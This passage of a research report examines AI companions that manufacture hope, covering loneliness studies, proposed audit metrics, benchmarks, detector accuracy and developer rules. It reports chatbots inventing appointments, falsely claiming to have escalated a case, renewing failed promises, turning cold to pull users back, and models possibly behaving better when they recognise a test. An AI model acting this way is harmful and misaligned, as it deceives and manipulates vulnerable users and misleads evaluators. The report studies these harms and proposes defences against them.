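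### When lonely people seek companions

Most of the research has trouble separating cause from effect. If companion users are lonelier than other people, the companions may have made them lonely, or they may have looked for a companion because they were already lonely (reverse causation). A third factor, such as anxiety, could also cause both loneliness and companion use. The survey *Chatbot Companionship* (2024) shows how much such a factor could matter. Loneliness had a correlation of 0.10 with the length of chatbot sessions and 0.53 with neuroticism, a tendency towards worry and low mood. Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation in loneliness that goes with each, which is about 1% for session length and 28% for neuroticism.

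*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom also donated their chats. Only 12% said companionship was their main reason for using it. But 51% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe their relationship with their chatbot, and almost everyone who donated chats had at least one conversation in which they treated it as a companion. Asking people why they use a chatbot may therefore miss many who treat it as a companion.

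People who used Character.AI intensively had higher wellbeing on average, but people who used it mainly for companionship had lower wellbeing. The gap was wider among those who used it intensively or confided in it a lot. We would expect roughly this pattern if companions harmed the people most involved with them, but also if the unhappiest people had the most to confide.

Zhang and colleagues found that people with fewer friends and relatives to rely on were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship, which supports reverse causation. But the link was weak. Social network, age, gender, relationship status and length of use together explained only about 3% of the differences in who sought companionship, and single people were slightly less likely to seek it. So having few close relationships probably can't explain all of the gap in wellbeing, but the survey doesn't rule out other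 causes, such as depression or a recent loss.

The study appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026 as *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*. In Stanford's announcement (Stanford, 2026), Diyi Yang, one of the researchers, said that many people "actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". The announcement also says that opening up to chatbots made some people feel worse. Both claims go beyond the survey's evidence, because it compared different people at one time and didn't follow anyone as they started to confide in a chatbot.

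Studies that follow the same people over time can check whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study that followed adults in four English-speaking countries for 12 months. Lonely people were more likely to turn to chatbots for company later, and people who did so tended to become lonelier. If both findings are true, loneliness and chatbot use could reinforce each other, even if each effect is small. But the study wasn't an experiment, so it can't rule out other causes. A divorce, for example, could lead someone to start talking to a chatbot and also keep making them lonelier for months.

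Evidence about real-life romance is similarly mixed. In a survey reported in PsyPost's *Are AI lovers replacing real romantic partners*, some people with virtual partners were less inclined to marry, possibly because they idealised virtual romance. Those who felt happy and competent with their virtual partners had more positive views of marriage. Again, confident people may enjoy both kinds of relationship more. Long studies that could test this are rare. According to RC Trust's *A Structured Survey of Longitudinal Studies on Social AI Companions* (2026), most research on companions measures people only once.

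### Two weeks without AI

Another way to avoid reverse causation is to have some existing AI users stop. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States gave up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Browser software blocked more than 30 assistants.

People who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely than those who gave it up for one day, by 0.10 standard deviations. They also saw more people in person and felt better supported. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have put to a chatbot. The time they spent working didn't change significantly. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the blocks ended, although only 442 of the 625 participants answered that last survey.

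Even this small effect is surprising, because these people mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks. Only about 3% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. The benefit was larger for people who had had an account for longer, but it didn't depend on how many minutes a day they used ChatGPT. Perhaps long-standing users have stopped asking colleagues for help with tasks like spreadsheets, and so chat with them less.

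Participants knew which group they were in, and some may have made a point of seeing friends during their two weeks without AI. They had also agreed in advance to give up AI in exchange for $40 a week. Someone who believed ChatGPT was about to introduce them to a soulmate would probably have refused, so the trial may have missed the people for whom stopping matters most.

Giving up AI had no significant effect on people's emotional state or broader wellbeing. The theory of manufactured hope predicts that people would be no worse off without the chatbot, but the same would be true of many useful tools, such as spreadsheets, that we don't expect to make people happy.

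### Whether people are attached or addicted

Researchers disagree about what to call the pull that some users feel toward AI companions. Attachment theory, first developed to explain how children bond with their parents, describes four signs of attachment: staying close to someone, being distressed by separation, going to them for comfort, and drawing enough security from them to explore the world. According to Harvard, De Freitas argues that users of AI companions show all four. In one of the studies cited, 14 Replika users had made the chatbot part of routines such as lunch or bedtime. In another, users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member.

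Others see addiction, which a common framework from the psychologist Mark Griffiths identifies by six signs: the activity dominates a person's thoughts, changes their mood, takes up more and more time, causes distress when it stops, conflicts with the rest of life and draws them back after they try to quit. *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou et al., 2026) looked for these signs in 8,207 accounts of interactions with AI companions, extracted from 248,830 Reddit posts. Chatbots that acted as romantic partners were most often linked to changes in mood. Disruption to users' lives and relationships was more common with chatbots that acted as coaches or guardians, which suggests that the risks aren't limited to romantic relationships.

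*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* analysed 334 Reddit entries about addictive use and identified three types. Some people couldn't stop role-playing, some relied on a chatbot for companionship, and some fell into "epistemic rabbit holes", chasing one answer after another. Allan Brooks's three weeks of mathematics with ChatGPT resemble the third type, although ChatGPT isn't generally considered a companion app.

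Reddit posts can show that some people experience their use as an addiction and what that is like, but not how many do, particularly when researchers search for the word "addiction", as they did for the 334 entries. Nobody diagnosed the users. Some of the signs are also very easy to meet. One is using something to change your mood, which people also do with music and exercise.

The paper on the three types acknowledges critics who want evidence of serious harm and say that too few people have been shown to suffer bad consequences or function less well. For comparison, the World Health Organization defines gaming disorder as losing control over gaming, putting it ahead of other interests and carrying on despite the harm, typically for 12 months. None of the trials described here lasted nearly that long.

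The sceptics are probably right, at least for now, to doubt that there is a distinct addiction. The evidence for attachment is a little stronger. Over the month, people in Kirk and colleagues' trial became sadder about leaving a model, and many took time to say goodbye to it. Still, people are also sad when a favourite television series ends, and sadness at parting is only one of the four signs of attachment.

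The product may also be part of why people find it hard to quit. In 2025, Character.AI told people who tried to delete their accounts that they would lose everything, including "the love that we shared". A user who then decided to keep the account might call it a relapse, even though the company's message may have influenced the decision.

Manufactured hope can harm people whether or not their use counts as addiction. The appointments that ChatGPT invented would have harmed Micky Small even if she never met any definition of addiction.

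### Whether influence builds up over time

In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, how much a month of conversation with a warm chatbot affected people depended on the outcome measured. After a month, belief that AI systems are really conscious was about five percentage points stronger among people who had talked to a warm model than among those who had talked to a cold one. There was no clear difference after a single conversation. The month of warmth had no measurable effect on people's emotional or social health.

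A claim that relief cycles wear people down over months therefore needs its own evidence. Time may not be the most important factor. If a chatbot slips a quiet argument against someone's politics into conversation every few days, that person has no wish to be persuaded and may barely notice. But a woman who longs to hear that her brother will call might believe the chatbot the first time it says so, because it makes the promise openly and she wants it to be true.

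### A test that only takes promises away

No ethics board should allow an experiment that gives false promises to a random half of a group of lonely people. A better experiment would borrow from Zhao and colleagues and only take something away. The researchers would work with a provider whose chatbot already renews failed promises, and would recruit consenting adults who had used it for months.

Software would detect when the model was about to renew a promise that had already failed, such as by giving a new date for a brother's call. It would randomly send either that reply or an equally warm one admitting that the earlier prediction was wrong and that the chatbot had no way to predict when he would call. If the honest reply were colder, people who left might be reacting to the coldness rather than the honesty. Users would always get the honest reply if they were in crisis or if the promise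 involved medicine, money or travelling to meet someone. At the end, the researchers would tell all participants which promises had been groundless.

The researchers would record whether each person came back within a week, and ask about enjoyment, loneliness and mood for at least three months. If hope brings people back, those who got the honest reply should return less often and be no worse off. If they return just as often, company or habit is the better explanation. If they return less often but feel lonelier, the promises had been helping them in some way.

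The trial could be much smaller if researchers randomly assigned the replies at that moment instead of giving some users an honest chatbot from the start. If 60% of people returned after a renewed promise and 50% after an honest reply, about 385 people in each group would be enough to meet the usual standards of an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the researchers instead compared whole groups of users, and only 2% of them ever received a renewed promise, the difference would shrink to 0.2 percentage points and each group would need nearly a million people.

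## Signatures that evaluators could measure

Software must be able to recognise a renewed promise before anyone can replace it with an honest reply, or before a company can measure how often its chatbot makes such promises. Both tasks require signatures, which are patterns in conversation records that people or programs can count and that point to manufactured hope. The promise record and the five measures below are the author's proposals, and nobody has tried them on real conversations.

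### A record of every promise

The basic tool is a list of every promise of relief a system makes. Each entry records what the system said would happen, by when, on what grounds, and whether it happened. The entry for the second appointment ChatGPT gave Micky Small would read: her soulmate arrives; 24 May at 3:14 p.m.; no grounds; not kept.

Some messages that encourage people to return don't belong on the list. Chen and Hiniker describe a companion that used to send a user off to school by saying it wanted to hear that night how everything had gone. This invites him back without promising him anything. Events in a story the user asked for don't belong either, unless the character promises something outside the story.

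Evaluators can most easily judge whether a promise has grounds when it concerns what the system itself will do. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) built a checker for promises a chatbot can't keep, such as "I will remind you tomorrow" from a chatbot that can't run again until the user writes. A language model picks out the promises in a reply without access to the chatbot's list of tools, and fixed rules then compare each promise with that list. For example, a promise to email a summary is empty if the chatbot has no email tool. The checker needs only the reply and the system's settings, so it can catch an empty promise before the chatbot breaks it.

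Tang and colleagues tested models on 293 requests for things like reminders and callbacks. When four small open models had no tools and no information about whether they would run again, 45.9% of their replies contained an empty promise or a false claim to have done something. The rate for GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, was 4.4%, though it was also the judge. The researchers always report needless refusals alongside these failures, because a chatbot that refused everything would never make an empty promise.

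Evaluators need a broader check for promised relief. All 293 requests asked for something to happen later, whereas Small never asked for a soulmate. Many promises also concern other people, and evaluators can't tell from a list of tools whether someone's brother will call. In those cases, they should check what information the system had. A text in which the brother said he would call on Sunday would be adequate grounds for the promise, but the general fact that families often reconcile would not.

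Many outcomes will remain unknown because users don't always say what happened. Evaluators should report how many are unknown and how many promises had no date. Otherwise a provider could improve its score by making the chatbot vaguer, since a promise like "he'll call when he's ready" can never be proven wrong.

### Five measures

The kept share is the number of promises kept divided by the number whose result is known. The renewal share is the proportion of failed promises that the system follows, in the next session, with a new promise of the same relief. A relief cycle should produce a low kept share and a high renewal share.

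Exit dependence measures whether promises cluster around attempts to leave:

P(promise given an exit signal) − P(promise given no exit signal)

The first term is the share of replies to exit signals that contain a promise, and the second is the same share for all other replies. A result near zero means that the AI makes promises about equally often whether or not the user signals that they may leave. A high result would mean that it makes them more often when the user may leave, which is also when abusive partners tend to promise to change.

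Evaluators could also look at all the times a user feels better after a message and measure how often the system had caused the distress. The companion on BIMOBIMO that blocked its user during quarrels and then took her back would score high.

The last measure is whether the system becomes less warm when the user talks to it less. Evaluators would rate the warmth of the system's first message after a period of light use and compare it with first messages after normal use. Later messages are less informative because they partly reflect the user's own tone.

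### An invented log

In this invented example, the woman with the estranged brother talks to a companion five times in three weeks, starting on a Thursday. Warmth is a 1-to-5 rating of the companion's first message.

| Day | Replies | Warmth | What happens | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 4 | She is sad about her brother. When she says goodnight, the companion says he will call by Sunday, and she feels better. | A: a call by day 4. No grounds. Failed. |
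| 5 | 12 | 4 | She is upset after waiting by the phone all Sunday. When she says goodnight, the companion says he lost his nerve and will call by Thursday. She feels better. | B: a call by day 8. No grounds. Failed. |
| 9 | 10 | 4 | The companion admits that it can't know when he will call. It offers to help her write to him next time. She says goodnight and it wishes her the same. | C: help with a letter. Good grounds. Kept. |
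| 10 | 8 | 5 | They write the letter, and she feels better. She says goodnight and it wishes her the same. | None |
| 21 | 8 | 1 | The companion greets her with "Oh, so you remembered me." She apologises, it forgives her, and she feels better. When she says goodnight, it says her brother will answer by Sunday. | D: an answer by day 25. No grounds. Not yet due. |

Three promises have known results, and the companion kept one, so the kept share is 1/3. This average doesn't show that the companion kept the promise that was in its power and that both promises about the brother failed.

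The renewal share is 1/2, because the companion replaced promise A with promise B but answered the failure of B honestly. On day 21, however, it again promised that the brother would get in touch. If a renewal counted no matter how late it came, the share would be 2/2, so evaluators should set the time limit before they look at the data.

The companion sent 50 replies, 5 of them to goodbyes. Three of those 5 contained a promise (0.60), compared with 1 of the other 45 (0.02), so exit dependence is 0.58. Five goodbyes are far too few for a reliable estimate, and the 95% confidence interval for the 0.60 rate runs from about 0.23 to 0.88.

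She felt better four times, and the companion had caused the distress in two of them, once with the failed promise about Sunday and once with the cold greeting, so the share is 2/4. The Sunday case is debatable because she was already sad about her brother, but she said the wait by the phone was why she was upset.

Warmth averaged 4.3 after gaps of up to four days and was 1 after the gap of eleven days. One long gap isn't enough to establish a pattern, and the provider might have changed the model in the meantime. All five measures mean little without data from many users, and none can show that the promises made her use the app more.

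### What existing benchmarks cover

A benchmark is a standard set of tests for comparing models. Several published in 2025 and 2026 touch on manufactured hope, but none of those described here tracks a promise until it is due.

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with 660 prompts designed to provoke manipulative behaviour and found it in 48% of cases. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) uses 368 prompts covering 31 behaviours found in Reddit posts about AI companionship, such as expressing love for the chatbot or preferring it to people. Both benchmarks test only a single reply, so they can't show a system renewing a promise.

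*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested longer conversations. A language model plays one of four people, such as a widowed retiree looking for something to do, who becomes more attached to the chatbot over up to 12 exchanges. In a matched control conversation, the same person doesn't become attached. Other models score each of the chatbot's replies from 0 (keeps a boundary) to 3 (actively encourages the attachment).

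| Benchmark | Length of a test | Closest measure | Scores | Separate sessions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kran and colleagues | One reply | Fostering friendship to retain the user | 77% on average, from 41% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to 97% (Llama 3 70B) | No |
| Kaffee and colleagues | One reply | Keeping the user talking, for example with follow-up questions | All four models encouraged companionship more than they set boundaries | No |
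| Singh and colleagues | Up to 12 exchanges | Repeated reassurance, and distress when a session ends | Overall, from 0.139 (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.987 (an older Grok model) out of 3 | Only pretended gaps |
| Tang and colleagues | One request | Promises that the system can't carry out | 45.9% for small open models, 4.4% for GPT-6.1 Sol | No |

The DarkBench scores are mainly of historical interest because the tested models date from 2024 or earlier. The CoMPASS scores are the most recent for companionship, but they cover models that consumers could use for free in April 2026.

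CoMPASS ranks models more reliably than it measures the gaps between them. Claude Sonnet 4 played the users and was also the main judge, which could have biased the results because two other Claude models got the best scores. A second judge, GPT-5.2, put the eight models in almost the same order. But the worst score was only 2.4 times the best with GPT-5.2 as judge, compared with 7.1 times with Claude Sonnet 4, and the two judges reached opposite conclusions in 10 of 24 planned comparisons. They agreed only weakly on repeated reassurance, the signal most relevant to promised relief.

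CoMPASS also starts from pressure by the user. Singh and colleagues left out behaviour that the system initiates, so a case like Small's, in which ChatGPT introduced the soulmate, would fall outside the test. Some of the replies they collected contain promises. A Grok model told one user that it intended to be there "for as long as you need me", and both judges gave this reply the maximum score for encouraging attachment. A promise record would add that the model had no grounds for the promise, because its provider could withdraw the model at any time.

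Other benchmarks from 2026 could help with parts of the problem. *CompanionBench* (2026) tests companions in Chinese and English and tries to separate the substance of a reply from its warmth. This is useful because a groundless promise can sound very warm, so a test that rewarded warmth alone would reward it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes another benchmark, ImpactBench, as using simulated multi-turn conversations to extend evaluation from what models write to what happens to people. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) applies INTIMA's categories to personas who disclose something personal, and uses three judges instead of INTIMA's one. All three judges disagreed with one another only about 1.6% of the time, though two-to-one splits may have been more common.

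### Simulated users and matched conversations

Evaluators can catch a renewed promise only if the simulated user comes back after the first promise fails. A language model could play the woman with the estranged brother and, if the chatbot predicts a call, return in a new session to report that nobody called. Evaluators would need to move the product's clock forward and use its real memory, which may not have kept the prediction. In CoMPASS, simulated users could pretend that days or weeks had passed, but only within one conversation. Longer tests may also reveal more. In a single run of 36 exchanges, a Grok model ended up calling the user "my beloved".

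Simulation lets researchers run thousands of conversations without upsetting anyone, but it can't show whether a promise would bring a person back, because simulated users return when they are told to. Judges should also not know which version of a system they are scoring. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026), a simulation of students who consult a chatbot, reports that a label shown to the evaluating model influenced its judgements.

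A model may also behave better if it recognises a test. Singh and colleagues saw no sign in the replies that any model suspected its user wasn't human, but a model could notice without mentioning it. A simulated user who reports every failure on schedule might be especially easy to spot. To check, a provider could compare how often its system makes promises in tests and in replies to similar messages from real users. If promises were much rarer in the tests, the test results would be too optimistic, whatever the reason.

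Measuring exit dependence requires a different study design, because people who say goodbye differ from people who don't. De Freitas and two co-authors searched for farewells in three sets of conversations and found them in 11.5%, 11.8% and 23.2% of the conversations. People who had sent more messages were more likely to say goodbye, and the rate passed 50% in some of the longest conversations. Heavy users might therefore say goodbye more often and receive more promises, even if the goodbyes had no effect on the chatbot.

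Matched conversations remove this problem. Testers copy a conversation up to a certain point, add "I'm going to bed now" to one copy and "I'm sitting in bed now" to the other, and collect replies to both. If promises appear in 10% of replies to the goodbye and 5% of the other replies, testers would need about 435 of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They should draw the replies from many conversations, because hundreds of replies to one conversation would reveal little about the rest.

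This design gives good evidence about what triggers a promise, but it covers only the next reply. It also misses users who close the app without saying goodbye, who seem to be the majority. For those users, evaluators would have to look at the notifications that arrive after the user leaves.

### Donated histories and provider logs

Donated chat histories show what chatbots have written to real people over long periods. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The study coded both sides of the conversation, and one of its 28 codes covers a chatbot that misrepresents its abilities, including by claiming commitments it can't plausibly have.

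They also calculated how often the chatbot showed a given behavior within three messages of a particular signal from the user. After a user expressed romantic interest, for example, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely than usual to express it too. Researchers could use the same method to study goodbyes and promises.

Histories like these come from people with unusual experiences, and they show what happened outside the chat only if the user mentions it. They also leave cause and effect unclear. Moore and colleagues found that conversations went on more than twice as long after a romantic message. The romance may have kept people talking, or people may be more romantic on evenings when they have time to talk.

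A provider's logs contain much that users never see. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) compared what a companion called Lita said about itself with its users' opinions and its internal records. Nine colleagues at a Japanese company used Lita for about a month and rated its memory at or above the midpoint of the scale. Nobody could have discovered by chatting with Lita that two of its three memory layers had never combined new observations with old ones as designed. The software compared observations by splitting them at spaces, which the Japanese entries didn't contain.

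Ikeda and Ishikawa label each of the companion's claims as supported, contradicted or unresolved, and evaluators could label promises the same way. ChatGPT's claim that it had reported Allan Brooks's case to OpenAI would count as contradicted. Evaluators could also use logs to check whether the model's input included an earlier prediction when it made the next one. Better memory might prevent the renewal if the earlier prediction was missing. Otherwise, the model repeated a promise despite having the evidence that it had failed.

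Logs include everyone who uses the product and record when they return and which version of the model they talked to. But only the provider has them, and it may not want to publish what it finds. Searching intimate conversations for signs of dependence is also a form of surveillance. Nguyen and colleagues warn that companies could reuse such signals to increase engagement. A company that can detect which users respond to promises could also target those users with more promises.

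### What annotators found in 114 conversations

The November 2026 study by Nguyen and colleagues shows how well people and software can find related patterns in real companion chats. It concerns emotional overreliance, meaning reliance on an AI for emotional support that becomes more intense, compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces a person's autonomy. The team used earlier research to list 14 behaviours that may indicate overreliance and, separately, 35 harms. The behaviours range from sharing private matters to giving the chatbot authority over important personal judgements, and the harms from sadness to divorce.

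The 114 conversations came from 110 adults and excluded pure storytelling. Three to five annotators read each conversation, and a label stayed only if a majority supported it. At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 72 conversations (63.2%), but in only 9.8% of the users' messages. Five conversations contained 60.7% of the messages with such a behaviour. At least one harm appeared in 12 conversations (10.5%).

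The most common behaviour, found in 58 of the 72 conversations, was treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, which includes calling it a friend. Nguyen and colleagues stress that no single behaviour shows a problem, so the 63.2% is not the share of people who rely too much on a companion.

The annotators agreed fairly well. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The median alpha was 0.76 across the 36 labels for which they could calculate it (0.73 for the behaviours and 0.78 for the harms). The other 13 labels were harms that nobody found. Agreement was lowest, at 0.531, for compulsive return, in which a user keeps coming back despite trying to stop or knowing that the use has bad consequences.

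Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether three open models, Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7, could detect the behaviours. They scored the models with F1, which combines the share of real cases a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one version reached an F1 of 0.70 and met a second threshold of 0.80 for overall balance. The best F1 scores for those 12 behaviours ranged from 0.70 for treating the chatbot as a genuine companion to a perfect 1.00 for feeling less alone.

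These scores are probably a little too high. The researchers tried about two dozen combinations of model and instructions for each behaviour and reported the best one. They used the same data to choose it and to score it. The perfect score is based on only seven examples from four conversations.

Every detector missed every example of the two rarest behaviours, which were users saying they no longer needed to talk to other people (five examples) and compulsive return (one example). Compulsive return is the behaviour most relevant to a relief cycle, and data on when people open the app would probably reveal it better than their messages do. Invented conversations could supply more examples for testing, although a detector that finds invented cases may still miss real ones. *CompanionSim* (2026) generates such conversations for 16 chatbot behaviours in seven kinds of use, with one model writing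 both sides.

The study's main limitation for detecting manufactured hope is that its labels mostly cover what users do. In one conversation, a chatbot promised to keep a user updated, and she replied that it sometimes didn't seem to care whether she came back. The annotators could label her distress but had no label for the promise. In another, the chatbot said it wanted to share a theory, and the user stopped replying before it did. To detect manufactured hope, annotators would also have to label the system's promises, its excuses and any admission that an earlier promise had failed.

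### Why most alarms could be false

A detector that does well in a test can still be wrong about most of the conversations it flags in use if the behaviour it looks for is rare. Suppose a detector flags 90% of the conversations that contain a renewed promise (its recall) and correctly passes 95% of those that don't (its specificity). The table shows the expected results for 10,000 conversations.

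| | 20% contain a renewed promise | 1% contain a renewed promise |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 2,000 | 100 |
| Real cases found | 1,800 | 90 |
| False alarms | 400 | 495 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 82% | 15% |

In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, one case in five was real, as in the 20% scenario, and they caution that their results don't carry over to real use. Some of the behaviours appeared in far fewer than 1% of messages. Users claimed the chatbot was uniquely understanding or irreplaceable in only 16 of 12,726. With the same recall and specificity, about 2% of the alarms for that behaviour would be correct.

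In a study by Moore and colleagues, two of the researchers read every message that their software had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. The software was right about 69 of 81 messages on suicide but only 82 of 133 on violence, even though the team had set it to flag only the clearest matches.

A second check can remove most of the false alarms. If another detector with the same accuracy reviewed the 585 alarms in the 1% case, it would keep 81 of the real ones and about 25 of the false ones, so about 77% of the remaining alarms would be right. This assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if both are language models reading the same text. A human reviewer might make more independent mistakes, but would have to read private conversations.

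False alarms also distort estimates of how common the pattern is. In the 1% case, the detector flags 5.85% of conversations, so a provider that published that figure would overstate the problem almost sixfold. Evaluators can correct for this if they know the detector's accuracy:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

Here, that gives (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.01, the correct 1%. The correction is sensitive to small errors. If the evaluators believed the specificity was 94% when it was really 95%, they would get a negative number.

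Comparing two versions of a model is easier than judging individual conversations. If a new version doubled the true rate from 1% to 2%, the flagged share would rise from 5.85% to 6.7%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, a provider would need about 13,000 conversations with each version, a small number for a popular app. The flagged share could also rise because the new version's writing style caused more false positives, so people would still have to read a sample of conversations from both versions.

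## Norms for developers and the rules proposed in law

A provider that can detect a renewed promise still has to decide what its chatbot should write instead. The author proposes the seven rules below. The first five concern the chatbot's replies, and the last two, decisions only the provider can make. In the sample messages, the user is the woman whose brother has stopped speaking to her, and Marta is a companion character.

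| Rule | A message that keeps it | A message that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Promise only what the system can do or has grounds to expect | "I can't know whether he'll call. I can help you write to him tonight." | "He'll call by Sunday. I'm certain." |
| When a promise fails, admit it and don't renew it | "I told you he'd call by Sunday, and I had no basis for that. I can't give you another date." | "He must have lost his nerve. Give him until Thursday." |
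| Keep warmth independent of use | After two weeks away: "It's good to hear from you. How have you been?" | After two weeks away: "I'd started to think you didn't care." |
| Accept goodbyes | "Goodnight. Sleep well." | "Wait, I've just realised something about your brother." |
| Don't create distress and then offer to relieve it | "Dinner with Priya sounds fun." | "You chose Priya over me. Stay and make it up to me, and we'll be fine again." |
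| Put no paywall inside a quarrel or a crisis | "You've used today's free messages, but you can finish this conversation." | "Marta is still hurt. Upgrade now to make up with her." |
| Announce changes to memory or character | "Marta moves to a new model on 3 March and may sound different. You can save your chats before then." | "I haven't changed at all. You must be imagining it." |

### Hope that has grounds

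A promise with adequate grounds can't be manufactured hope, so a system that always followed the first rule would hardly need the second. But people in distress often need hope, and a chatbot that answered every anxious question with "I can't know that" might leave them worse off than a slightly optimistic one would.

The rule allows a good deal of hope. A chatbot can tell someone whose relationship has just ended that most people feel better in time, because that is generally true, but it can't honestly say that she will by the end of the month. It can also promise things it can do itself, such as helping with a letter, which give her something to look forward to that doesn't depend on anyone else.

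Developers could overcorrect by training a model never to make commitments, which would make it useless for errands and little comfort to a user in a crisis. A provider that counts groundless promises should therefore also count needless refusals to commit.

The second rule has two parts because an apology alone doesn't end a relief cycle. Micky Small says ChatGPT apologised after the first failed meeting but then arranged a second. The chatbot may make a new promise only if it has new grounds. For example, if the brother texts to say he'll ring on Thursday instead, the chatbot can reasonably tell the user to expect a call then.

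To follow this rule, a system needs a record of its own predictions. Without one, it can't admit in a new session that an earlier prediction failed, so the provider has to store each prediction and, if the user reports it, the result.

An honest admission may still hurt someone who has waited months for a reunion. They could take it as the end of all hope, so the chatbot should also offer something practical. If the person seems to be at risk of suicide, the chatbot should respond to that first. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) compared 12 American state laws in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* and found that all of them require a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring the user to help.

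### Steady warmth and clean goodbyes

If a companion turns cold when someone stays away and affectionate when they come back, its affection becomes a reward for using the app. The third rule prevents this but doesn't set a required level of warmth, so a provider could comply by making its chatbot equally cold to everyone.

That could do harm too, as Replika's users discovered in 2023 when their companions seemed to turn cold. Kirk and colleagues found that a model's warmth made no measurable difference to people's emotional health over a month, but they didn't test what happens when a familiar companion loses its warmth. The evidence is therefore stronger for avoiding sudden changes than for any particular level of warmth.

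The fourth rule needs exceptions, because a chatbot sometimes has a good reason to delay a goodbye, such as an unsaved file. A simple test is whether the farewell itself contains everything the user needs. "Goodnight, and remember that your form is due at nine" passes because the user is free to go, while "There's one more thing you should know" fails because she has to stay to find out what it is. If a user's goodbye suggests that she may hurt herself, the chatbot should respond to that and not simply wish her goodnight.

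The same rule should apply to notifications and to the account deletion page. Character.AI's warning that a departing user would lose "the love that we shared" would break it. Dating apps offer a precedent for regulating such messages. Some sent teasers like "someone likes you" to bring people back or sell them a subscription. Chen and Hiniker report that Match Group, which did this, came under a permanent order from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The order restricts deceptive advertising and requires clearer disclosures and simpler cancellation.

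### Drama that adults ask for

Many adults want dramatic fiction, and quarrels and reconciliations are a large part of romance. If the fifth rule banned every jealous character, it would deny companion app users what they can find in most novels.

Consent settles many of these cases. A user who asks for a jealous lover can have one, provided the character stops when she steps out of the story and tells it to. The AI boyfriend on Maoxiang that kept making scenes sexual after its user complained would break the rule, however the story began. The system also shouldn't infer consent from enthusiasm. Small says she never asked for role play, and ChatGPT could have asked whether she wanted a story.

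Some cases will remain difficult, such as a user who chooses a stormy romance, enjoys it for weeks and then gradually becomes miserable without asking the character to stop. The chatbot could occasionally step outside the story to check whether the user still wants it to continue this way. This would interrupt the fiction and irritate some users, but it would leave the decision to them.

Payment needs separate treatment because users spend real money during fictional quarrels. On BIMOBIMO, the user whose AI boyfriend blocked her during arguments paid for extra messages. Providers can reasonably reply that every message costs them money and that a free allowance has to end somewhere. The sixth rule only restricts where it ends. A provider could let the user finish the conversation, or stop counting messages while a character refuses to speak to her. It should also state the price in a plain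 notice, not in the character's voice. A few people would stage quarrels to get free messages, but that seems a small loss.

### Telling users what has changed

When a provider changes a character without telling anyone, a user may conclude that she did something wrong, or keep trying to bring the old character back. Advance notice won't remove the grief, but it gives her the right explanation and time to prepare. It also makes it harder for the character to promise that its old self will return when nobody plans to restore it.

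Urgent repairs can't always wait for a notice period. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering update in April 2025, a week's delay would have exposed more people to it. In such cases the provider should tell users on the same day. The provider doesn't have to announce every technical change. OpenAI may run one of its Dots on several models in a single day, and users who got a message about each switch would soon ignore them all. The provider should announce changes that users are likely to notice. It can test for this beforehand by showing unlabeled replies from both versions to a sample of people.

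### What to train on and what to audit

Rules about a model's replies will probably fail if the provider's training rewards replies that break them. In conversations about relationships, loneliness or distress, a provider shouldn't reward a model for return visits, session length or messages sent after a goodbye. The same limit should apply when the provider chooses between finished versions of a model, since selecting the version that brings most people back can produce the same behaviour as training a model to bring them back. Meta's practice of optimising its social chatbots for engagement would break this rule.

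People come back to a good tool because it works, and OpenAI tracks whether they return for that reason. But return visits also rise when someone comes back to ask why a promise hasn't come true. A provider could keep counting visits to plan its computing capacity or notice a failing product, but a better reward would come from asking users, after the promised date, whether the advice or prediction turned out well. This would be slower than counting visits and less complete, because some users won't answer and those who do may not be typical.

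An audit should report how many promises the system kept, how often it renewed failed ones and whether it made more of them when users were saying goodbye. It should also report how often the system asked for payment during a quarrel or crisis. Outside auditors could review a random sample of conversations with names removed and publish the results for each version of the model. Teams responsible for growth shouldn't see which users the detectors flag.

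### What developers have committed to

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution that describes how its Claude models should behave. Claude shouldn't flatter people or try to increase their engagement or reliance, and should be engaging only in the way "a trusted person who cares about our wellbeing" would be. Its confidence should also match the evidence, and it shouldn't manipulate people. Claude would clearly fall short of that standard if it promised a stranger that their brother would call by Sunday.

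In October 2025, OpenAI added a section headed "Respect real-world ties" to its equivalent document, the Model Spec. The section discourages replies that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance. That month, OpenAI also announced that it would include emotional reliance in its standard safety testing of new models. It estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, then more than a million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot.

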